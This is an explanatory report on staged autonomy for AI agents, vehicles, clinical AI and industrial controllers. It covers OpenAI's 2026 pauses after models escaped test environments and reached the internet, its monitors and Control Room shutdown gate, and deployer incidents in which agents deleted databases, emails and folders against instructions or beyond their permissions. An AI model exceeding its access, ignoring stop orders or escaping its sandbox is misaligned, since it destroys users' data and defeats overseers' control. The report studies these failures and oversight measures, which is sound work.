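|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

After 300 clean runs, the agent's true failure rate may be well below the bound, or even zero, but an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would also produce 300 clean runs about once in 20 attempts. A deployer who can't accept ten failures a day needs a longer record.

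AWS's window of 50 actions looks short by this standard. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day fills it in 72 minutes. The AWS score measures more than whether actions succeed, but even 50 perfect actions can't rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent.

A deployer who keeps checking until the agent passes weakens the gate further. Suppose the gate is 50 clean actions in a row and the agent fails on 2 per cent of actions. The agent has a 36 per cent chance of passing in any one window of 50 actions, but a 99 per cent chance of passing in at least one of ten separate windows. The full record of 500 actions would contain about ten failures, so the deployer should review all of it, not only the latest window.

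The 3/*n* bound also requires independent trials, and an agent's actions often aren't independent. If the records agent deletes 300 customers' records in six batches, using one date filter per batch, every deletion in a batch is right or wrong for the same reason. The company has seen closer to six trials than 300. Six clean trials are compatible with a wrong filter in up to 39 per cent of batches.

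Someone also has to notice the failures. If reviewers catch only half of them, the bound doubles, and the failure rate could be as high as 2 per cent even after 300 runs that look clean. The unchecked work that Khan and K S found is therefore a problem for any promotion rule that counts errors.

### When the record no longer applies

A record covers one agent doing one kind of work. It contains no trials of a new model or new tools, so the mail-order company had reason to make its stronger model wait for approval. A new kind of task can also weaken the record, even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the records agent has made 3,000 clean deletions, 2,970 of simple accounts and 30 of accounts with open invoices. The bound is 0.1 per cent overall, but 9.5 per cent for accounts with open invoices. If the company now gives the agent mostly those accounts, the 9.5 per cent bound is the relevant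 one.

Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies. A test report can be genuine and recent but cover conditions different from those the agent now faces. In Shajari's example, a firm tests a trading agent under certain assumptions about how markets behave, and then a severe disruption makes those assumptions false. The model, tools and strategy haven't changed, but the firm no longer has applicable evidence for letting the agent trade alone. Shajari's system would limit the agent to smaller trades, require human approval or allow it only to give advice. It could restore the agent's authority once the firm had evidence that applied to current conditions.

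Demotion can also come too late to stop an action the system has already approved, such as an order waiting in a queue. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approval, so that the system can refuse an order with an old number just before the order takes effect. Tests of this design have used only simulated trading.

After a change, a deployer can rebuild part of an agent's record without waiting for new live work. AWS proposes testing every change to the agent's instructions, configuration or tools in a separate environment before release. Khan and K S suggest comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks. Both methods can show that the agent got worse at familiar work, but provide little evidence about tasks nobody has tried yet.

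A clean record is least useful for ruling out rare and severe failures. Suppose the mail-order company wants to rule out an agent that wipes the whole customer table once in every 100,000 actions. It needs 300,000 clean actions, which takes 300 days at 1,000 a day. But an agent with that failure rate would, on average, wipe the table three times in those 300 days. Whatever the failure rate, ruling it out takes enough trials for an agent with that rate to fail three times on average. A company that can't accept even one such failure therefore can't safely test for it in live use.

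The deployer therefore needs other evidence, which it can get by testing the agent on deliberately dangerous cases. AWS would block a release after a single unauthorised tool call in such a test. The deployer can also limit the damage an agent can do, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, so that deletions can be reversed. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions, and controls that don't depend on another AI model. It also warns that an agent may behave deceptively during an evaluation, in which case more tests of the same kind would add little.

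### How OpenAI withdrew and restored autonomy in 2026

OpenAI limited or stopped its own agents several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff used it internally, with monitoring and limited access. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case, it published results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only to an internal Slack channel.

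Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, and it gave staff a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

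This is close to what the promotion proposals recommend, including a limited first stage and a demotion. The evidence for restoring access was weak, though. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions caught, and it noted that the model might not repeat an action in a replay. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm because it timed out.

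A more serious incident led to a wider withdrawal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted way to execute code, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this in August, smaller training runs had resumed, but it was holding back the largest planned run until those runs provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

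In September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant to restrict it to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own safeguards, before it could end the pause. The company expected to have to pause again in future (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

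The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. It had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. Training now runs without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, so the earlier terms were not fully restored.

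Reports differ on when the incident happened. NDTV gives 2 September, while IANS, citing OpenAI's report, gives 20 September. The later date fits ANI's report that the pause began 11 days before 1 October. ANI seems to be counting from when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. Condon dates the decision on the wider pause to 25 September, which would make that pause about six days long.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decided for itself that it had met them. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a route that takes more effort may still exist. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards,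 but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November as a permanent gate on its research agents. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe. The software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output, and a decision to stop a job takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. This last rule already covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

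OpenAI has also agreed to let outside evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, which Feng and colleagues suggested could issue autonomy certificates, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators will publish reports, but the agreement as ITPro describes it doesn't let them decide how much autonomy a model gets, as a certificate issuer would.

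According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI postponed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, then released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Anthropic delayed a training stage and temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. Neither company had announced a general halt by 24 November, according to the article.

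## How is autonomy switched on in stages in vehicles, robots, plants and clinics?

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California has to satisfy a state regulator, whereas OpenAI judged its own agents. Machines that do physical work also often have a fallback, such as a safety driver or an older control system, so an operator can take autonomy away without stopping the work.

### Driverless vehicles

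California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for three stages. A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer them to the public. The current rules date from 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each of the two testing stages, and heavy trucks must complete 500,000. A heavy truck therefore needs a million test miles before deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

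These distances can expose frequent problems but can't rule out rare ones. By the 3/*n* bound, 50,000 miles without a serious crash is compatible with a rate of one every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Most of the evidence about severe crashes therefore has to come from the safety case that the DMV also requires, which covers the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's operations.

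A permit applies only to the conditions the manufacturer described. Inside Global Tech lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days the vehicles run. The DMV can also scale back a company's permission by restricting the size of its fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. First responders must have access to a manual override and be able to reach the company within 30 seconds.

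The best-known demotion under the earlier rules was Cruise's, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

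On 24 October, the DMV moved Cruise back to the first stage by suspending its permits for driverless testing and deployment, leaving it only the permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because Cruise had not at first shown the DMV footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to federal regulators. A regulator that relies on a company's own records can judge whether the company is ready for a stage only if those records are honest.

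Other states have left more of the decision to companies. In spring 2025, the self-driving truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Texas didn't require a permit like California's at the time. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the seat at the request of Paccar, which had built the trucks and was concerned about their prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its system could drive safely without the observer, and neither company attributed the change to a driving error.

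### Prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the health company Doctronic also has three stages. Doctronic's AI system handles 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

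State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the requirements for the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the original terms. Physicians would review each of the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system would send renewals itself and physicians would review them all afterwards. Physicians would then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement names several performance measures, including how often physicians agree with the system, but gives no pass mark for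 any of them.

It also counted all 192 medicines in the agreement together, so the first stage could have ended with fewer than two patients per medicine on average. The state has since changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. Like Weber and Taneja's rule of promoting one skill at a time, this prevents a good record on hay-fever tablets from giving the system autonomy over blood thinners.

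Physicians agreed with Doctronic's system less often in the pilot than its early evidence suggested. The company's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. A state spokesperson told Axios that the system's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 per cent of cases (Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026)). TechTarget reports that in the first five months of the pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that is about 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the reviewing physician disagreed with and that would have gone straight to a pharmacy without review.

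When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI isn't necessarily wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. The AI also tended to be too cautious. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

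After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

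Utah's newer agreements do set pass marks. Legion Health's pilot also covers prescription renewals, while Nolla Health's system diagnoses acne and writes new prescriptions for creams and gels. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, for which the AI must not make the decision.

| Pilot | Reviewed before the prescription goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later checks | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
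| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No pass mark in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

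Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement on its recommended renewals would fall short of both of the other companies' thresholds. But if physicians agree with each other only about that often, a second physician would fall short too. A company could still reach 98 per cent by having its system escalate every doubtful case. That would be safe, but physicians would have to do much of the work that the pilot is meant to take off them.

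The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician approves every renewal in the first stage. This doesn't answer the objection to the second stage. The American College of Physicians is concerned about any plan to let an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, arguing that a refill request is sometimes a physician's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

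The results so far can't settle that dispute because they cover only supervised work. The pilot was still in its first stage when Fierce Healthcare described it, after the five-month results came out. The state has since removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of medicines. The pilot can continue beyond the agreement's October 2026 end date only if the state extends it.

The licensing board has had more influence over the acne pilot, which began on 5 October. Nolla met the board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Newer pilots like this one also have an explicit rule for reducing the AI's autonomy. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell the state within 24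 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription before it goes out.

### Cooling systems and chemical plants

In factories and data centres, an AI system usually starts by giving advice. In 2016, Google reported that a machine-learning system was recommending settings for the pumps, fans and other cooling equipment in its data centres, and that human operators decided whether to apply them. The recommendations saved energy, but the operators found that applying them took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, Google had let the system control the cooling directly in several data centres.

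Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded actions with low confidence estimates and chose the most efficient remaining action within the safety limits. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against the operators' own limits before applying them. These limits were narrower than the equipment required, so Google gave up some energy savings for a wider margin of safety.

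Operators could end AI control at any time, and the local system would take over with its conventional rules. The local system also took over automatically if the AI system lost contact or broke a limit. Google reported savings of about 12 per cent when direct control began and about 30 per cent nine months later, as the system gathered more data.

The local control system could check a proposed water temperature against a numerical limit. This is easier than working out from a conversation whether the user meant to authorise a deletion, as an automated reviewer for a coding agent has to do. The fallback was also ready to use, because the conventional rules had run the same cooling equipment for years.

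In a more recent case, the automation company Yokogawa developed an AI controller for a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Operators had been adjusting the column's valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't handle it. Yokogawa first trained the controller on a simulated plant, and in early 2022 the controller ran the real column for 35 days. ENEOS Materials then kept it in use for about a year before adopting it permanently in 2023. The 35 days were all in winter, so the longer period added evidence that the controller also worked in summer temperatures.

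### The Remote Agent fault

Remote Agent was NASA software that could plan a spacecraft's activities, carry out the plan and diagnose faults without step-by-step commands from Earth. In May 1999, NASA let it control Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out new technology. On the second day, Remote Agent did not switch off the ion engine when the plan required. Ground controllers realised it had stopped carrying out the plan.

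The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes running at the same time interact with a particular timing. In simplified form, one process checked whether an event had happened and, if not, slept until a signal woke it. Programmers normally lock these two steps together so that nothing can happen between them, but this lock was missing. The signal came between the check and the sleep, so the process missed it and kept waiting. A second process was waiting for the first, so neither could continue.

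The team had tested the software extensively on the ground, but this exact timing had never come up, and more tests of the same kind would probably have missed it too. A model checker, a program that systematically works through the possible orders of events, could have found the fault. In 1997, NASA researchers had used one on another part of the software and found a fault of the same type, but nobody had applied it to the part that later failed. After the flight, a separate group did so and found the fault quickly.

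The controllers stopped Remote Agent and went back to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software, which was still working. Once the team understood the fault, it judged that the same timing was very unlikely to recur and decided not to change the software during the flight. Three days after the failure, the team gave Remote Agent control again for a shorter run of about six hours, and it met the experiment's remaining goals. The team could take this risk because it knew the cause and had just shown that it could regain control.

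### Home robots with a remote operator

Some robots go on sale before they can do most of their work alone. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. The company advertised that NEO would do some chores by itself. For others, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee controlled the robot remotely and saw the home through its cameras. 1X planned to use these sessions to train the robot to do more alone. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal at the time, a human operator controlled the robot during every chore.

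1X let owners approve each remote session and mark parts of the home as off limits. These controls cover the remote operator's access, but 1X decides when its model is good enough to take over a chore. If a robot has emptied a dishwasher 100 times under remote control, its hands and arms can do the job, but the model itself has had no trials because a person made all the decisions. To test the model before it acts unsupervised, 1X would have to let it do the chore while the operator watches and steps in when necessary.

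### Who holds the gate

In California, a regulator decides when a vehicle can move to the next stage. In Utah, the AI office and the agency that licenses the profession concerned jointly decide whether to start a pilot. Google, ENEOS Materials and NASA, as operators, decided about their own equipment. NEO's maker decides which chores the robot can do alone. Aurora's case shows that the maker of one component can effectively control the decision even when the operator disagrees.

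An operator has good reason to be careful when it would bear most of the loss itself. If Google's cooling had failed, it would have damaged Google's own servers. But the pedestrian in San Francisco had no agreement with Cruise, and a patient can't easily judge whether an AI system has missed a drug interaction. People in their position need someone else to decide when a system may act alone, which is the main argument for giving that decision to a regulator.

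But regulators get most of their evidence from the companies they regulate. The DMV relies on manufacturers for mileage and crash reports, and Utah's first results came from Doctronic's physicians. Utah now says that it audits key figures and that outside evaluators will examine new proposals. If those evaluators test the systems directly, the state will have some evidence that doesn't come from the company asking for more autonomy.

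## What have deployers reported after letting agents act alone, and how often does it happen?

Most of what the public knows about agent malfunctions comes from the people who deployed the agents, often in a social media post written within a day or two of the damage. Five cases come up repeatedly in the press. Four involve deleted files or records, and the fifth is a 13-hour cloud service outage. In at least two of the five, the user had told the agent not to act, although people usually describe these cases as examples of agents having too much autonomy.

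### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes. The fullest account of what followed is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

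Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor supplies its own. One rule, which the agent later quoted, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of program code, so the rule didn't strictly cover a database at a cloud provider. Cursor also has a mode that asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. But PocketOS never published its configuration, as the blog VibecodedThis points out, so it's unclear whether anyone had deliberately let the agent run commands without approval. Crane is certain that nobody asked it to delete anything.

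The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. When the agent found login details that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This required a token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the live database was gone in nine seconds. This was over-reach, an action that serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised.

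The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

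*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the database on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. By then the first version of the story had spread widely. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported a partial backup and lasting gaps, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss".

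Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputed this on Railway's behalf. He wrote that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to a single project, and that the token in this incident had the widest access available, but he conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious to customers. He also confirmed that deletions from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the route the agent used were immediate. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that route.

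Crane also blamed Cursor, but Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic. The excessive access and missing delay were configuration faults that explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model produced it afterwards.

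### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Her instruction served as an observe mode, but it was only a sentence in the chat, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete messages.

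The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On Yue's real inbox, the agent started deleting emails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of it running a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to end the process.

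According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

The size of the loss is uncertain. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it couldn't independently verify what happened to the inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database (2026) describes only an attempt to delete. Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, an opinion article, claims that Yue lost valuable data but gives no evidence. Email services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so she may have been able to restore them.

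The main dispute is about the stop messages. PC Gamer quotes an X user who replied to Yue that the word "stop" on its own would have halted the agent. All of Yue's messages contained other words. If the reply is right, the agent had an emergency control, but a worried user could easily miss it.

Yue widened the agent's access from a test inbox to a real one and kept the same approval rule, but the rule stopped working after the change. Nobody had switched on autonomy.

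### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days trying out Replit's coding agent, according to AgentVault (2026). He was "vibe coding", describing the product he wanted and leaving most of the programming to the model, which by design gave the agent a lot of independence.

Lemkin then withdrew that independence by declaring a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that he told the agent 11 times, in ordinary language, not to make changes. But the agent could still write to the live database. During the freeze, it chose to recreate the database tables as the "cleanest" fix for a problem, and destroyed more than 1,200 records.

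Lemkin posted at the time that the agent had told him it couldn't restore the data, but that he then restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a user who ordered a freeze would no longer have to rely on the agent to obey it.

Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of someone deliberately turning on autonomy. But the failure happened after that autonomy had been reduced, and the reduction was stated only in the conversation.

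### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025 an engineer at AWS used Amazon's agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. Kiro had the same permissions as a human operator. According to @IT, Kiro concluded that the best solution was to delete the live environment and rebuild it. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's regions in China.

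Amazon rejected this explanation when the Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. The company blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

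Both accounts can be true. Someone with too much access can pass it on to an agent, which can then choose a drastic repair that few engineers would consider for a minor bug. Amazon has described the configuration fault in some detail but has said little about the agent's choice. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in which explanation people accept. It also hasn't published whether the engineer approved the deletion, so the public can't tell whether Kiro acted alone.

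### A home folder

The last case is the least documented. In December 2025 a user of Claude Code reported asking it to tidy up the software packages in an old project. The agent ran a command that deleted the user's whole home folder, including the keychain where a Mac stores passwords. @IT, drawing on a collection of incidents published by the software company Docker, reports that the user couldn't recover the data.

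At the time, Claude Code asked before each shell command unless the user had changed the setting, so the user must have either relaxed the setting or approved the command. It is unclear from the published account which happened. If the user approved the command, the failure was in human review, not autonomy. Claude Code's countdown for deletions of critical folders would now apply to this command.

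The only source for the story is one person's report, which no outside investigation has confirmed. In a similar case, a photographer in Greece used an agent to sort files and lost them all. He admitted he was partly to blame for trusting it so much, according to ICAEW, the British accountants' body.

### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Had someone let the agent act alone? | Instruction against acting | Lasting loss | Fault |
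|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Not public | General rules against destructive commands | Apparently none | Token with too much access and no delay, plus over-reach by the agent |
| Yue | No | Yes, to wait for her decision | Unverified | Instruction lost, by her account |
| Replit | Yes, until the freeze | Yes, repeated 11 times | None, by Lemkin's account | Live access left open, plus changes against instructions |
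| Kiro | Not public | None reported | None reported beyond the outage | Excessive permissions, according to Amazon |
| Home folder | Unclear | None reported | Files and passwords | Not established |

In every case, the agent had access to something it didn't need to change for the task. In the Yue and Replit cases, the only safeguard against such a change was a written request, which, unlike a deny rule, works only if the model follows it.

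None of these deployers followed the advice of AWS or of Weber and Taneja to measure an agent's record before promoting it, so the cases can't show whether careful promotion works. Yue came closest to a trial stage when she used a test inbox for weeks, but she had no threshold for ending it. The cases do show that people treat an agent as supervised even when it has full access and only an instruction to behave well.

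### Surveys of deployers

Five cases can't show how common such failures are, but companies have tried to find out by asking deployers. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported in September that most UK firms had seen an agent misbehave in a way that affected the business or its customers. TechRadar filed the story under the name of Dataiku, a company that sells AI software to large businesses, so Dataiku is the likely sponsor.

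The headline figure means little without a definition of "gone rogue". One manager might use the phrase for a deleted database and another for an agent that sent a customer the wrong discount code, and each firm would count as one "yes". A firm with one agent would also count the same as a firm with a thousand.

For an earlier Dataiku survey, The Harris Poll interviewed 812 "data leaders" in eight countries in August 2025, 102 of them in the UK (Tech Touch Asia's *Dataiku* (2025)). They held senior positions in companies with revenues of at least $1 billion or the regional equivalent. If the 2026 survey had a similar UK sample, a result of 55 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the true share behind "over half" could easily be under half. The result would also describe large companies, not UK firms in general.

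Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* describes a much milder kind of trouble, citing a Dataiku survey in which 59 per cent of respondents said that AI hallucinations or inaccuracies had caused business problems in the past year. A wrong figure in a report can cause such problems without the AI system taking any action. In the same survey, 74 per cent said they would go back to human-run processes if the AI's error rate exceeded 6 per cent. This is a rule for withdrawing autonomy, but respondents could apply it only if they had measured the error rate.

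A more frequently repeated claim is that 80 per cent of organisations have seen their agents take unintended actions. AgentVault, a vendor, attributes a version of it to unnamed "industry surveys". The figure appears to come from a single survey published in May 2025 by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling who can access company systems. The research firm Dimensional Research questioned 353 IT professionals for SailPoint, and 80 per cent said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions. The most common kind, which 39 per cent reported, was accessing systems without authorisation.

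AgentVault restates SailPoint's finding more strongly, saying that the same 80 per cent have met "risky or unexpected behaviour" from agents in live use. SailPoint's figure is for unintended actions, which need not do any harm. Its respondents worked in IT and had responsibility for security, so they were more likely than other staff to know about such actions, and perhaps more likely to worry about them.

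The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise (2026), which surveyed more than 800 business respondents around the world with support from Rubrik, a data security and recovery company. It reports that 98 per cent of organisations have already had a disruptive incident related to an agent, and that 90 per cent of leaders say they deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate them. According to ITWeb, the research firm Gartner predicts that by 2029 at least 70 per cent of organisations using agents will have had a significant service, security or cost incident partly due to inadequate controls. The survey's "disruptive" incidents probably include quite minor ones, since Gartner's forecast would be oddly low if 98 per cent of organisations had already had a serious incident.

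Dataiku, SailPoint and Rubrik all sell products that companies might buy to deal with the problem, so they benefit from high figures, and broad questions are the easiest way to get them. But the surveys may also miss incidents, because managers can report only what somebody noticed. The evidence supports the claim that many large organisations have had some unwanted behaviour from an agent. It can't be used to compare countries or years, because the questions differed from survey to survey.

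In a survey by the company Monte Carlo, cited by ICAEW, 64 per cent of enterprise leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. Some of the incidents that deployers report may therefore come from agents that never went through a supervised stage.

### Databases of published incidents

Incident databases use narrower definitions than the surveys and report much smaller numbers. In October 2026, ITWeb reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database contained 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. They included unauthorised deletions of files and databases, intrusions into computer systems, financial transactions and interference with controls for shutting an agent down.

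The Vienna database's total of thirty incidents in more than four years is a poor measure of how often such incidents happen. According to the same ITWeb article, OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which its agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Counted separately, those cases would exceed the database's total, but if they were counted as one incident, a single entry could represent dozens of failures.

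Another catalogue, by the technology research firm AIMultiple, gives a very different total. It lists 104 incidents for 2025 and 33 for 2026 up to May, including attacks on AI systems as well as failures of the systems themselves. In 2025 there were 51 safety failures and 47 attacks that exploited a security weakness, and the rest involved exposed data. The 2026 incidents include only 8 safety failures and 23 such attacks. At that pace there would be about 19 safety failures in all of 2026, down from 51. The drop does not necessarily mean that agents have become safer, because the count also depends on what journalists find newsworthy and how quickly the compilers find the reports.

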